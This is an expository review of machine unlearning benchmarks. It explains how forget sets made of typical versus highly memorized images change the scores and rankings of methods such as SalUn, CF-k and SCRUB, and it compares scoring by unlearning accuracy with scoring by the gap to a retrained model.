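# How the choice of data to forget changes the results of machine unlearning benchmarks

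## Unlearning, typical and atypical examples, and two ways to score success

Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. To test an unlearning method, researchers pick some of the training examples, apply the method and measure how the model has changed. Most benchmarks use randomly chosen examples, but the results depend heavily on which examples are used. A method that does well on random examples can do badly on very ordinary ones or very strange ones, and the ranking of methods can change too. Researchers also disagree about which examples are hard to unlearn, and much of that disagreement comes from scoring success in two different ways.

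### Why anyone removes data from a trained model

Machine unlearning began with privacy law. Data-protection rules give people a "right to be forgotten", but deleting someone's photograph from a company's files does not change a model that has already learned from it. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition about this problem, which drew nearly 1,200 teams at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In the competition's scenario, an age predictor had been trained on photographs of faces, and some of the people in them then asked for their data to be deleted.

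The other common reason for unlearning is bad data. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, mention mislabelled examples and poisoned ones, which an attacker plants to corrupt the model. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) uses unlearning to remove the influence of people with noisy data from models that estimate how engaged someone is. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, also mention biased data and copyrighted material.

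These motives lead to different expectations of how the model will behave after unlearning. An age predictor that has unlearned one ordinary face will probably still guess that person's age, because it learned the same pattern from thousands of other faces. If a child's face was mislabelled "70" in the training data, the model should stop predicting "70" for that face after unlearning the example.

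### The retrained model as the standard

The *original model* is the result of running a training procedure $A$ on all the training data $D$. The *forget set* $S$ holds the examples whose influence the unlearning method should remove, and the *retain set* is the rest of $D$. An unlearning method starts from the original model and returns an *unlearned model*. The standard of comparison is the *retrained model*, which comes from running $A$ from scratch on the retain set alone and so carries no influence from the forget set. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (Luo, Yin and colleagues, 2026) still uses these definitions.

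Retraining would solve the whole problem, but it is too slow for large models, especially when deletion requests keep arriving. An unlearning method therefore has to be much faster than retraining to be useful. The NeurIPS competition limited entries to roughly a fifth of the time retraining takes.

How close should the unlearned model be to the retrained one? Comparing the weights of two single models doesn't work, because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order, so they end in different places. The formal definition therefore compares distributions, meaning all the models that each procedure could produce and how likely each one is. An unlearning method achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $B$ of possible models,

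$$\Pr[\text{retrained} \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in B] + \delta,$$

$$\Pr[\text{unlearned} \in B] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{retrained} \in B] + \delta.$$

The definition takes its form from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely an outcome can be under one procedure than under the other, and $\delta$ allows a small additional difference. Suppose $\delta$ is zero and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 2. If 10% of retrained models classify a certain photograph as a frog, then between 5% and 20% of unlearned models must do so. The definition has two inequalities because an unlearned model can either keep behaviour that retraining would have removed or show behaviour that retraining would never have produced.

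Unlearning is exact when $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero. For neural networks, the only known way to achieve this is to retrain all or part of the system. For example, one can split the data among several smaller models and retrain only those trained on the deleted examples, but this saves no computation when the forget set is spread over all of them. Faster methods are approximate, and in general nobody knows their $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

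Researchers can estimate $\varepsilon$ by experiment. Triantafillou and colleagues produced many retrained models and many unlearned ones, then looked for the rule that best distinguished the two groups by their outputs on each forgotten example. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, no such rule can have both a low false-positive rate and a low false-negative rate. This method follows the definition about as closely as an experiment can, but it takes a great deal of computing, so most papers use simpler measures on a handful of models.

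### Methods and measures

Fan and colleagues describe most approximate methods as minimizing a loss on the retain set plus $\lambda$ times a loss on the forget set. Families of methods differ mainly in the second term.

Fine-tuning sets $\lambda$ to zero and continues training the model on the retain set, in the hope that it forgets the data it is no longer trained on. Gradient ascent methods increase the model's error on the forget set. Used alone, this tends to ruin the model's performance on other data, so later versions such as NegGrad+ and SCRUB combine it with training on the retain set.

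Relabelling methods train the model to give wrong labels to the forget set. The simplest, Random-label, picks these labels at random. A final group of methods updates only some layers of the network. CF-k fine-tunes the last $k$ layers on the retain set, while EU-k resets those layers to random values before retraining them. The families overlap, as in SalUn, a relabelling method that appears in many comparisons and changes only the weights most relevant to the forget set.

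For classifiers, the basic measures are three accuracies. *Forget accuracy* is the share of the forget set that the model still classifies correctly. *Retain accuracy* and *test accuracy* are the same measure on the retain set and on new examples, and they show how much the method damaged the model's performance on other data.

The fourth usual measure is a *membership inference attack*, which uses a model's outputs to guess whether an example was in its training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on. In the version that Zhao and colleagues used, the attacker records the unlearned model's confidence on equal numbers of retained and test images, trains a small classifier to separate the two groups, and then runs the classifier on the forget set. The score is the share of images in the forget set that the classifier labels as not in the training data.

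The right score is below 100% because some forgotten images closely resemble retained ones. Even a retrained model is confident about them, so the attack takes them for training data. The choice of attack also matters, and *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports results for a stronger one, called RMIA, alongside the attacks from earlier unlearning papers. Luo and colleagues trained 502 models in a test where retraining removed one known example at a time, so each deletion was certain. At a fixed false-alarm rate, their membership test still missed many of the deletions. Some became detectable when the test also used the network's internal activations, but others went undetected by every method they tried. A membership test that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that an unlearning method has failed.

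### Typical and atypical examples

Whether a retrained model still recognizes a deleted image depends on the image. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, put a number on this. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the *memorization score* is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(D)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(D \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i].$$

The first term is the chance that a model $h$ gets the example right when the example was in its training data. The second is the same chance when only that example was removed from the training data.

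Suppose a dataset contains two pictures labelled "bird", and models that trained on them always get both right. One shows a pigeon in full view against a clear sky. Models that didn't train on it still get it right 99% of the time, because the data contain many similar pictures. Its score is 0.01, and it is *typical*. The other shows a nightjar asleep on dead leaves, with its outline almost invisible. Models that didn't train on it get it right only 10% of the time. Its score is 0.90, and it is *atypical*, because a model usually has to memorize it to get it right. The pigeon would also be atypical if someone had labelled it "frog", because nothing else in the data would lead a model to that answer.

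Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 images. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead estimated it by training thousands of models, each on a random 70% of the data. For every image, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more. When the researchers looked at the images, those scoring near zero were clearly typical, and those near one were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled pictures.

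Feldman argues that good models memorize so much because real data have a long tail. A class like "bird" contains many subpopulations, such as different species photographed in close-up, in foliage or in the sky. A few are common and many are rare. In a training set of $n$ images, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation makes up about one in $n$ of all pictures, more of its members will probably turn up later, and memorizing the single example helps with them. If it is far rarer, memorizing the example doesn't help. A learner can't distinguish these cases from one example, so to keep the useful examples it must also memorize useless ones, including some with wrong labels.

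A learner that does not memorize rare examples can be much less accurate. In Feldman's numerical example, about 17% of 50,000 samples from a standard long-tailed distribution appear only once. A learner that does not fit its data well does about 7 percentage points worse than the best possible learner, which has an error of about 15%. Experiments agree with the theory. When Feldman and Zhang removed the most memorized 32% of ImageNet, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random 32%. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples also helps a model with new combinations of rare features. However, a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), warns that memorization can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that some of the proofs assume idealized settings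 and may not apply to ordinary datasets.

An example's score roughly predicts how much an unlearning method must change the model to forget it. When the score is near zero, the original model already treats the example much as a retrained model would, and when it is near one, the two disagree. The prediction is only rough because the score measures the effect of leaving out one example, while a forget set may hold thousands. Two near-identical nightjar pictures, for instance, can each have a low score because the model can learn either one from the other. If both are in the forget set, the retrained model sees neither, so it may treat them differently from the original model despite their low scores.

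In *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) built artificial data in families of similar records, deleted one record and retrained the model. They call the retrained model's error on the deleted record the "deletion floor". The median error was 0.326 times the model's usual test error when the record had no relatives in the data, and 0.041 times, about eight times lower, when one relative remained.

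### Two scores, two verdicts

There are two ways to turn forget accuracy into a verdict. The first is an absolute score, *unlearning accuracy*, which is one minus forget accuracy. It goes up as the model gets more of the forget set wrong. The second is the *gap to retraining*, the difference between the unlearned model and the retrained model on the same measure, where smaller is better. Papers often print both. *CoUn* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, defines unlearning accuracy and then ranks methods by an average gap over four measures:

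$$\text{Gap} = \tfrac{1}{4}\big(|RA - RA^*| + |UA - UA^*| + |TA - TA^*| + |MIA - MIA^*|\big).$$

Here $RA$, $UA$ and $TA$ are retain, unlearning and test accuracy, $MIA$ is the membership inference score, and a star marks the retrained model's value.

An invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. Two forget sets have 100 images each, one with typical images and the other with atypical ones. The original model gets all 100 right in both sets. The retrained model gets 99 right in the typical set and 40 in the atypical set. The example compares doing nothing, which returns the original model unchanged, with a method that leaves only 40 correct answers in each set.

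| Forget set | Model | Forget accuracy | Unlearning accuracy | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Retrained | 99% | 1% | 0 points |
| Typical | Doing nothing | 100% | 0% | 1 point |
| Typical | Method that lowers it to 40 | 40% | 60% | 59 points |
| Atypical | Retrained | 40% | 60% | 0 points |
| Atypical | Doing nothing | 100% | 0% | 60 points |
| Atypical | Method that lowers it to 40 | 40% | 60% | 0 points |

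The method beats doing nothing by 60 points on both sets when scored by unlearning accuracy. When scored by the gap, it is perfect on the atypical set but terrible on the typical one, where doing nothing is almost perfect. The method *over-forgets* the typical set, meaning that it makes the model do worse on those images than a model that had never seen them.

The invented numbers are realistic. Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 least memorized images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and retrained an image classifier on the rest. The retrained model still classified 99.7% of the removed images correctly. When they removed the 3,000 most memorized images instead, the retrained model classified 23.4% of them correctly.

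Which forget set counts as hard also depends on the score. Any sensible model has low unlearning accuracy on typical images, and even retraining reaches only 1% in the table. Searching for the set with the lowest unlearning accuracy, as Fan and colleagues do for their "worst case", will therefore tend to find typical images. The original model differs most from the retrained one on atypical images, which Zhao and colleagues call hard.

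The formal definition supports scoring by the gap from retraining. Polat and colleagues prove a limit on how far a method can raise the error on deleted data and still count as close to retraining. On an error scale from 0 to 1, if retraining leaves an expected error of 0.1, a method that raises it to 0.5 needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\log 5$, or about 1.6, when $\delta$ is zero. The same bound applies to the invented sets if the counts are averages over many training runs. Raising the error on the typical set from 0.01 to 0.60 then needs an $\varepsilon$ of at least $\log 60$, or about 4.1, which is a very loose guarantee. Doing nothing on the atypical set is even worse, because the error stays at zero where retraining gives 0.60, and no finite $\varepsilon$ is enough unless $\delta$ is at least 0.6.

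The absolute score is practical because it can be computed without training a second model. It also suits someone who wants a model to stop producing a certain kind of answer, wherever it learned to do so, because they want high error on that material regardless of how a retrained model would perform. Polat and colleagues are right to distinguish removing a behaviour in this way from removing the influence of particular records. Many evaluations don't clearly separate the two. According to *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), researchers commonly interpret low forget accuracy, a weak membership signal and high retain accuracy as successful forgetting, which overestimates success relative to a comparison with retrained models' internal representations.

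However, a method can have a small gap and still behave differently from the retrained model. For example, both can classify 40 images correctly, but not the same 40. Averaging can also hide a large error. If the method in the table matched retraining on the other three measures, its average gap would be under 15 points despite the 59-point gap on the typical set.

Every such comparison should include the original model, with no unlearning applied, as a baseline. Polat and colleagues show that for certain well-behaved training problems, deleting one of $n$ records changes the prediction by an amount at most proportional to $1/n$. The original model's predictions can then be very close to the retrained model's, so a method with a small gap may have achieved nothing.

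Random forget sets make all of this hard to see. Most images in a dataset like CIFAR-10 are typical, so a random set contains only a few atypical ones. Suppose it has 90 typical images and 10 atypical ones, with the same rates as above. The retrained model gets about 89 typical and 4 atypical images right, for a total of 93. An unlearning method can match that total, and so have a gap of zero, by getting 83 typical images and all 10 atypical ones right. It would then have damaged what the model should still know and kept everything the model had memorized.

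## A search for the images that are hardest to forget

Fan and colleagues built a search for the forget set on which unlearning does worst and used the search to compare nine unlearning methods. SalUn, the best of the nine on random images, fell to sixth on the images the search found, while CF-k, which adjusts only the last layer of the network, rose from sixth to first.

"Worst" here means the lowest unlearning accuracy, so the search is for images that are nearly the opposite of the memorized ones that Zhao and colleagues call hard.

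### The case against random forget sets

Fan and colleagues make two complaints about random forget sets. One is that scores vary too much from run to run. Their clearest example is SCRUB, a gradient ascent method, which they ran ten times, each time with a random tenth of CIFAR-10 as the forget set. Its unlearning accuracy averaged 12.42%, with a standard deviation of 19.82 points. But its accuracy on the retain set varied just as much, so some runs probably wrecked the whole model, and the variation may be due more to SCRUB than to random sampling. Retraining gave steady scores on random sets, averaging 5.28% with a standard deviation of 0.33 points.

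Their other complaint, that random sets hide the worst case, seems much stronger to me than the first would suggest on its own.

A random draw of several thousand images nearly always contains about the same mix of typical and atypical ones. This is why retraining scores so evenly across random sets, and why drawing more sets will not produce an extreme one.

### Two nested problems

Trying every possible forget set is infeasible because there are far too many ways to choose a tenth of a dataset, so Fan and colleagues treat the choice as an optimization problem. They give each training image $z_i$ a selection weight $w_i$, which is 1 if the image is in the forget set and 0 if it is not. The weights must add up to $m$, the size of the forget set.

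The problem has two levels. The lower level takes the current weights and produces an unlearned model $\theta_u(w)$. It trains the network to have a low loss $\ell$ (a measure of error) on the retained images and a high loss on the forgotten ones:

$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big[(1-w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\big].$$

The upper level then looks for weights that make this unlearning fail. Unlearning has failed, in the sense used here, if the model still has a low loss on the images it was supposed to forget. So the upper level minimizes

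$$f(w, \theta_u(w)) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma \sum_i w_i^2.$$

The second term keeps the optimization stable, and $\gamma$ is only 0.0001.

Weights of 0 or 1 do not allow small adjustments, so during the search Fan and colleagues let them take any value in between. The lower-level sum multiplies each image's loss by $1 - 2w_i$. Training therefore pushes the loss down for an image with weight 0 and up for an image with weight 1, while an image with weight 0.5 has no effect. At the end, the $m$ images with the largest weights become the forget set.

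### Why the implicit gradient vanishes

To improve the weights, the search needs to know how the upper-level objective changes when one weight changes. There are two routes. Changing $w_i$ changes how much image $i$ counts in the sum, and it also changes the unlearned model, which changes the loss on every image. The full derivative therefore has two parts:

$$\frac{df}{dw_i} = \underbrace{\ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\left(\frac{d\theta_u}{dw_i}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta f}_{\text{through the model}}.$$

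The factor $d\theta_u/dw_i$, called the *implicit gradient*, takes a lot of computation. One standard method needs the inverse of a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight in the network. ResNet-18, the image classifier in the main experiments, has about 11 million weights, so the matrix would have more than 100 trillion entries. The other standard method differentiates through every training step, which normally involves second derivatives too.

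Fan and colleagues take the second way but change the training rule. Ordinary gradient descent moves each network weight by an amount proportional to its gradient. Sign-based gradient descent uses only the direction, and moves every weight up or down by the same fixed amount $\beta$:

$$\theta_j = \theta_{j-1} - \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\theta \ell_{MU}(\theta_{j-1}; w)\big),$$

where $\ell_{MU}$ is the lower-level objective. Suppose the gradient for some network weight is 0.30. A tiny change in $w_i$ might make it 0.31, but the sign is still positive, so the network weight moves by exactly the same amount as before. The derivative of the sign function is zero everywhere except at zero itself, where it jumps. Each training step therefore contributes nothing to the implicit gradient:

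$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dw} = \frac{d\theta_{j-1}}{dw} - \beta \cdot 0 = \dots = \frac{d\theta_0}{dw} = 0.$$

The last equality holds because training starts from random weights $\theta_0$ that do not depend on $w$. The whole second part of the derivative disappears, leaving

$$\frac{df}{dw_i} = \ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i.$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.0001, the second term is at most 0.0002. An image that the model misclassifies has a loss of at least 0.69 under the usual cross-entropy loss, because the model gives its true label a probability of at most one half. In practice, the search therefore depends almost entirely on the loss and moves towards images with a low loss.

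A small invented case shows one step. Two images both have weight 0.5, and the forget set has room for one. Their losses are 0.01 and 2.01, and the step size is 0.1. Ignoring the tiny $\gamma$ term, the step lowers the weights to 0.499 and 0.299. They must still add up to 1, so the search adds 0.101 to each, giving 0.600 and 0.400. The low-loss image has gained weight even though its own derivative was positive. (With more images, some weights may hit 0 or 1, and the search finds the right constant numerically.)

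The search then trains a new unlearned model with the new weights and repeats. This alternation matters because a trained network has a low loss on almost all its training images, including those it has memorized. When the pigeon mislabelled "frog" has a low weight, the lower level trains on it, so its loss is low and its weight rises. Once the weight passes 0.5, the lower level trains against the image. No other image supports the wrong label, so the loss rises sharply and the weight falls again. The loss on a correctly labelled pigeon against a clear sky stays low even when the lower level trains against it, because training on all the retained pigeons keeps it low.

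The implicit gradient is zero because of the training rule, not the problem itself. Large enough changes to $w$ do flip signs and change the model, but the search direction does not account for this, so the search is not guaranteed to find the worst possible set. It still works well in practice. Fan and colleagues report that about 20 upper-level steps are usually enough, with ten passes through the data for each lower-level model.

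### Retraining on the worst-case set

The first test was to retrain a ResNet-18 from scratch without the selected images. With 10% of CIFAR-10 removed, the retrained model had an unlearning accuracy of 5.28% on random images and 0.00% on the worst-case set, meaning it classified every image in the worst-case set correctly without having trained on any of them. The membership attack score was 12.86% for random images and 0.00% for the worst-case set, so the attack classified every worst-case image as training data.

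No search could do better by this measure, since unlearning accuracy cannot go below zero. The very low variance on worst-case sets, which Fan and colleagues count as an advantage, is partly a result of scores being at this minimum.

The result was nearly identical when Fan and colleagues removed 1%, 5% or 20% of the images. In the supplement, they report that the worst-case set can grow to 34% of CIFAR-10 before the retrained model starts making mistakes on it. About a third of the dataset is so redundant that a network can learn to classify all of it from the other two thirds. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's unlearning accuracy fell from 25.06% on random images to 0.13% on the worst-case set, and on Tiny ImageNet from 36.40% to 0.78%.

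The sets also transfer between networks. Retraining one of four architectures without images selected using another gave much lower unlearning accuracy than retraining it without random images. This would be expected if the search finds ordinary pictures rather than quirks of a single network.

### Nine methods change places

The nine fast methods include most of those from the previous section, plus three others. $\ell_1$-sparse fine-tunes on the retain set while pushing many of the network's weights towards zero. Boundary shrinking relabels each forgotten image as a nearby wrong class, and boundary expanding relabels it as an extra class. The table gives the average gap to retraining over the four usual measures, with 10% of CIFAR-10 forgotten.

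| Method | Relabels the forget set? | Gap on random set (rank) | Gap on worst-case set (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | Yes | 1.89 (1) | 24.51 (6) |
| Fine-tuning | No | 2.00 (2) | 1.37 (3) |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | No | 2.31 (3) | 1.72 (4) |
| EU-k | No | 4.04 (4) | 3.28 (5) |
| Boundary expanding | Yes | 4.28 (5) | 34.70 (8) |
| CF-k | No | 4.36 (6) | 0.08 (1) |
| Random-label | Yes | 4.38 (7) | 24.88 (7) |
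| Boundary shrinking | Yes | 6.84 (8) | 37.22 (9) |
| SCRUB | No | 9.91 (9) | 0.82 (2) |

Some of the rankings on the random set mean little because the gaps are so small. SalUn beats fine-tuning by 0.11 points, and CF-k beats Random-label by 0.02. The worst-case set separates the methods much more clearly, with all five that don't relabel ranking ahead of all four that do.

CF-k scores best on the worst-case set because it barely changes the network. In these experiments it fine-tuned only the final layer, which left almost everything the network had memorized in place. Its unlearning accuracy on random images was 0.02%, compared with 5.28% for retraining. On the worst-case set the correct unlearning accuracy is zero, so a method that removes almost nothing gets a nearly perfect score. The comparison leaves out the original model, which would presumably have scored about as well as CF-k.

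SalUn's fall needs a closer look, because it comes almost entirely from one of the four measures. These are the scores on the worst-case set:

| Model | Unlearning accuracy | Attack score | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100.00 | 94.66 |
| CF-k | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.98 | 94.34 |
| SalUn | 0.96 | 96.43 | 99.98 | 94.03 |
| Boundary shrinking | 29.75 | 74.88 | 78.34 | 72.07 |

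After SalUn, the network still classifies 99% of the forgotten images correctly, yet the membership attack labels 96% of them as unseen. Relabelling has probably lowered the network's confidence in these images without changing many of its predictions. Ranked by the average of the three accuracies alone, SalUn comes second on both the random set and the worst-case set, so its drop to sixth depends on the membership attack.

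The drop is still real. A network that had never seen these ordinary images would be confident about them, and SalUn's network isn't. Anyone who could query it might notice that it is oddly unsure about certain plain pictures of ships or horses, and could guess that someone had asked to delete them. Without a retrained network for comparison, however, the 96% looks excellent. Fan and colleagues are right to say that relabelling methods give a false sense of effectiveness here.

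Boundary shrinking does more obvious damage. It makes the network misclassify 30% of the forgotten images, and accuracy on new images falls to 72%, compared with 87% when the forgotten images are chosen at random. The forgotten images closely resemble many retained ones, so training the network to misclassify them also makes it misclassify similar images.

### How far the reversal holds

The most robust part of the result is that relabelling methods do much worse on worst-case sets than on random ones. On CIFAR-10, SalUn's gap was between 18 and 26 points on the worst-case set at every forget-set size, compared with less than 3 on random sets. On CIFAR-100, it ranked first of eight methods on random sets, with a gap of 8.92, but seventh on worst-case sets, with a gap of 35.38. The gaps were 24 and 25 points on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the two other networks that Fan and colleagues tested.

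CF-k also ranked first on CIFAR-100 and on both other networks. On Tiny ImageNet, though, plain fine-tuning did best on the worst-case set, with a gap of 2.50 against 5.75 for CF-k. Methods that don't relabel are not always closer to retraining on worst-case images than on random ones. When only 1% of CIFAR-10 was forgotten, the gap for $\ell_1$-sparse grew from 1.66 on the random set to 3.62 on the worst-case set, because the method did more harm to the rest of the network's performance.

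SCRUB's jump from last place to second is the least secure result. The lower level of the search can use other unlearning methods, and Fan and colleagues repeated it with Random-label. On the resulting set, retraining again had an unlearning accuracy of almost zero (0.02%), and the relabelling methods again had gaps of 25 points or more. But SCRUB's gap was 11.16 points, compared with 0.82 on the first worst-case set. The same method can therefore perform quite differently on two worst-case sets, even when retraining has nearly the same unlearning accuracy on both.

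### What kind of images did the search select?

The derivation implies that the worst-case images should be redundant and easily learned, and Fan and colleagues checked this in several ways. The first check used a *coreset*, a subset of the training data that is good enough to train on by itself. If the worst-case images are redundant, the rest of the dataset should make a good coreset.

Networks trained on the images outside the worst-case set were more accurate on new images than networks trained on random subsets of the same size or on subsets chosen by Moderate, an established coreset method. On CIFAR-100, training on the best 90% or 95% of the images gave slightly better results than training on all of them. The differences between worst-case and random removal are small but consistent. With 20% of CIFAR-10 removed, test accuracy was 94.60% after worst-case removal and 94.04% after random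 removal.

This fits Feldman and Zhang's complementary finding that removing highly memorized images lowers accuracy more than removing random ones. It also means the search can be used outside unlearning to find data that a training set doesn't need.

The second check used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. Fan and colleagues trained a network to predict whether someone had blond hair, using a version of the data where blond hair was strongly associated with women. Blond women made up a large portion of the worst-case set. A network can classify them easily because their hair colour and gender both indicate the correct answer, so it loses little when some of them are missing. This is weaker evidence than the coreset test, because a group's share of the forget set means little unless it is compared with the group's share of the training data. A common group would also make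 up much of a random set.

In a third check, the network's predicted probabilities were more concentrated on a single class for worst-case images than for random images, which is another sign that the worst-case images are easy.

### Forgetting whole classes

The same search can select classes instead of single images. Fan and colleagues applied it to ImageNet, choosing 100 of the 1,000 classes to forget. They removed only 90% of the images in each chosen class, because a network retrained without any examples of a class would not learn to predict it, and all classes would then look equally easy to forget.

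The retrained network got 72.92% of the removed images wrong when the classes were chosen at random, but only 45.92% wrong for the worst-case classes. So the search found classes that a network can learn fairly well from a tenth of their pictures. Most were animals and insects, and they tended to lie near the edge of a map of the network's internal representation, away from most other classes.

The effect is much weaker than for single images, where the error fell to zero. The attack score also barely changed, from 98.78% to 98.56%. But the division between methods reappeared. Fine-tuning and $\ell_1$-sparse had gaps of 3.39 and 3.64 on the worst-case classes, while Random-label had a gap of 26.00. Random-label would have clearly ranked first on unlearning accuracy alone, because it made the network misclassify 99.89% of the removed images, but accuracy on the retained images fell to 39.70%,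 compared with 66.64% after retraining.

### Prompts that survive unlearning

Fan and colleagues also tried the search on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. They combined ten objects with ten painting styles to get 100 prompts, such as "A painting of Horses in Van Gogh Style", and selected ten of the prompts to unlearn. They used Erased Stable Diffusion, an unlearning method that changes the model so that a given prompt no longer influences the picture.

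A diffusion model generates a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in an image and removing it. The upper level of the search had no classification loss to minimize, so it looked for prompts where the unlearned model's noise estimates stayed closest to the original model's. After Fan and colleagues unlearned ten random prompts, the model stopped producing accurate pictures for them, but after they unlearned the ten worst-case prompts, it still produced pictures much like the original ones. Both unlearned models still responded normally to unrelated prompts.

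The evidence is a set of example pictures, with no count of how often each prompt survived unlearning, so it is hard to say how large the difference is. Unlike the classifier tests, this experiment aimed to remove a behaviour, so the unlearning has failed if the model still paints horses in the style of Van Gogh.

### Is there anything to erase?

For the image classifiers, the selected images are arguably not the worst case. A retrained model was not trained on the forget set, so its correct answers on those images come from the retained data and can't be a failure to forget. The original model gives nearly the same answers, so there is almost nothing to erase from its predictions.

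Fan and colleagues call retraining exact unlearning and judge other methods by how closely they match it. Yet they also describe low scores on the worst-case set as a failure to erase the data's influence, even when a method matches retraining almost perfectly. These statements can't both be right by the same standard. The gap to retraining is the better standard for deletion requests, and by that standard CF-k's result on the worst-case set is a success, though one that required no work.

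The objection has limits. A stronger membership attack might separate the original model from the retrained one even on these images. More importantly, Fan and colleagues propose the worst-case set as an adversarial test, which can be useful even when the right response is to barely change the model. People who ask for deletion will often have ordinary data. A method that damages the model, or makes it conspicuously unsure about their pictures, has a defect that tests with random forget sets mostly miss.

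The test can't detect a method that forgets too little. Fan and colleagues provide a way to check for this by reversing the sign of the upper-level loss, so that the search looks for high-loss images. They call these images the easiest-case set because the retrained model's unlearning accuracy on them is high, at 43.18%. *MUBox* (2025) similarly calls images with a high loss under the original model the "best case", and reports a forget accuracy of 67.30% after retraining without them.

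All eight methods that Fan and colleagues tested on the easiest-case set were further from retraining than they had been on random images. Fine-tuning did best, but its gap still rose from 2.00 to 9.10. The four relabelling methods had gaps of 11 to 18 points, about half their gaps on the worst-case set. The other four methods had much larger gaps on the easiest-case set than on the worst-case set. CF-k came last, with a gap of 27.24. Its network still classified 99.9% of the forgotten images correctly, compared with 57% for a network trained without them.

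## Forget sets sorted by memorization and by overlap with the retained data

CF-k looked nearly perfect on the ordinary images that the search selected but came last on the high-loss ones. Zhao and colleagues studied this kind of reversal by sorting the training images instead of searching among them. They ranked the images once by memorization score and once by position in the network's internal representation, then took forget sets of 3,000 images from different parts of each ranking.

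For them, a hard forget set is one on which unlearning methods end up far from the retrained model.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, a deeper network from the same family. Both training sets had 45,000 images, and each forget set was about 7% of the data. The experiments on overlap with the retained data also used Tiny ImageNet, with ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

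### The tug-of-war score

Lowering a network's accuracy on the forget set often lowers its accuracy elsewhere too. Zhao and colleagues combine the three accuracies into one "tug-of-war" score, or ToW:

$$\text{ToW} = (1-\Delta_S)(1-\Delta_R)(1-\Delta_T), \qquad \Delta_X = |a(\theta_u, X) - a(\theta_r, X)|.$$

Here $a(\theta, X)$ is the accuracy of model $\theta$ on data $X$, between 0 and 1. The unlearned model is $\theta_u$, the retrained model is $\theta_r$, and $S$, $R$ and $T$ are the forget, retain and test sets. A score of 1 means the two models have the same accuracy on all three sets.

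Take SalUn on the 3,000 least memorized images of CIFAR-10. Its forget accuracy was 81.278%, against 99.711% for the retrained model. Retain accuracy was 99.996% against 100%, and test accuracy 79.223% against 84.280%. So

$$\text{ToW} = (1-0.18433)(1-0.00004)(1-0.05057) \approx 0.774.$$

Because ToW is a product, good results on two measures can't make up for a bad result on the third. On typical images, the hypothetical method in the first section could have an average gap under 15 points, but its ToW could not be higher than 0.41.

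A variant called ToW-MIA replaces the first factor with the difference in membership attack scores. SalUn does far worse on this variant, scoring about 0.05 on the least memorized images. After SalUn, the attack labelled 96% of these images as unseen, compared with 1% after retraining.

Both scores require a retrained model, and Zhao and colleagues tuned each method's settings to get the best ToW. Their results therefore show roughly how well each method can do when a retrained model is available to tune against, and the methods would probably do worse in a real deployment.

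### Unlearning images the network has memorized

The low, medium and high memorization groups contain the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores nearest 0.5 and the 3,000 with the highest. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network correctly classified 99.7% of the low group, 73.6% of the medium group and 23.4% of the high group.

The table gives the ToW of each method on CIFAR-10. NegGrad uses only gradient ascent, and influence unlearning estimates how the weights would change if the forgotten images had been left out of training.

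| Method | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 |
| $\ell_1$-sparse | 0.914 | 0.816 | 0.629 |
| NegGrad | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 |
| Influence unlearning | 0.986 | 0.738 | 0.381 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 |
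| Random-label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 |

Every method that doesn't relabel does worse as memorization rises, as expected from the memorization score. Most of them forget too little when the images are highly memorized. Fine-tuning, for example, left accuracy on the most memorized forget set at 45.8%, compared with 23.4% for the retrained model.

The relabelling methods, SalUn and Random-label, rank last on the least memorized images and first on the most memorized ones. They push the network towards a wrong answer on every forgotten image, whether or not a retrained network would get it wrong. SalUn's accuracy on the forgotten images was 18 points below the retrained model's in the low-memorization group and 22 points below in the medium group. In the high group, its accuracy of 32.3% was about right, and closer to the retrained model's than fine-tuning's was.

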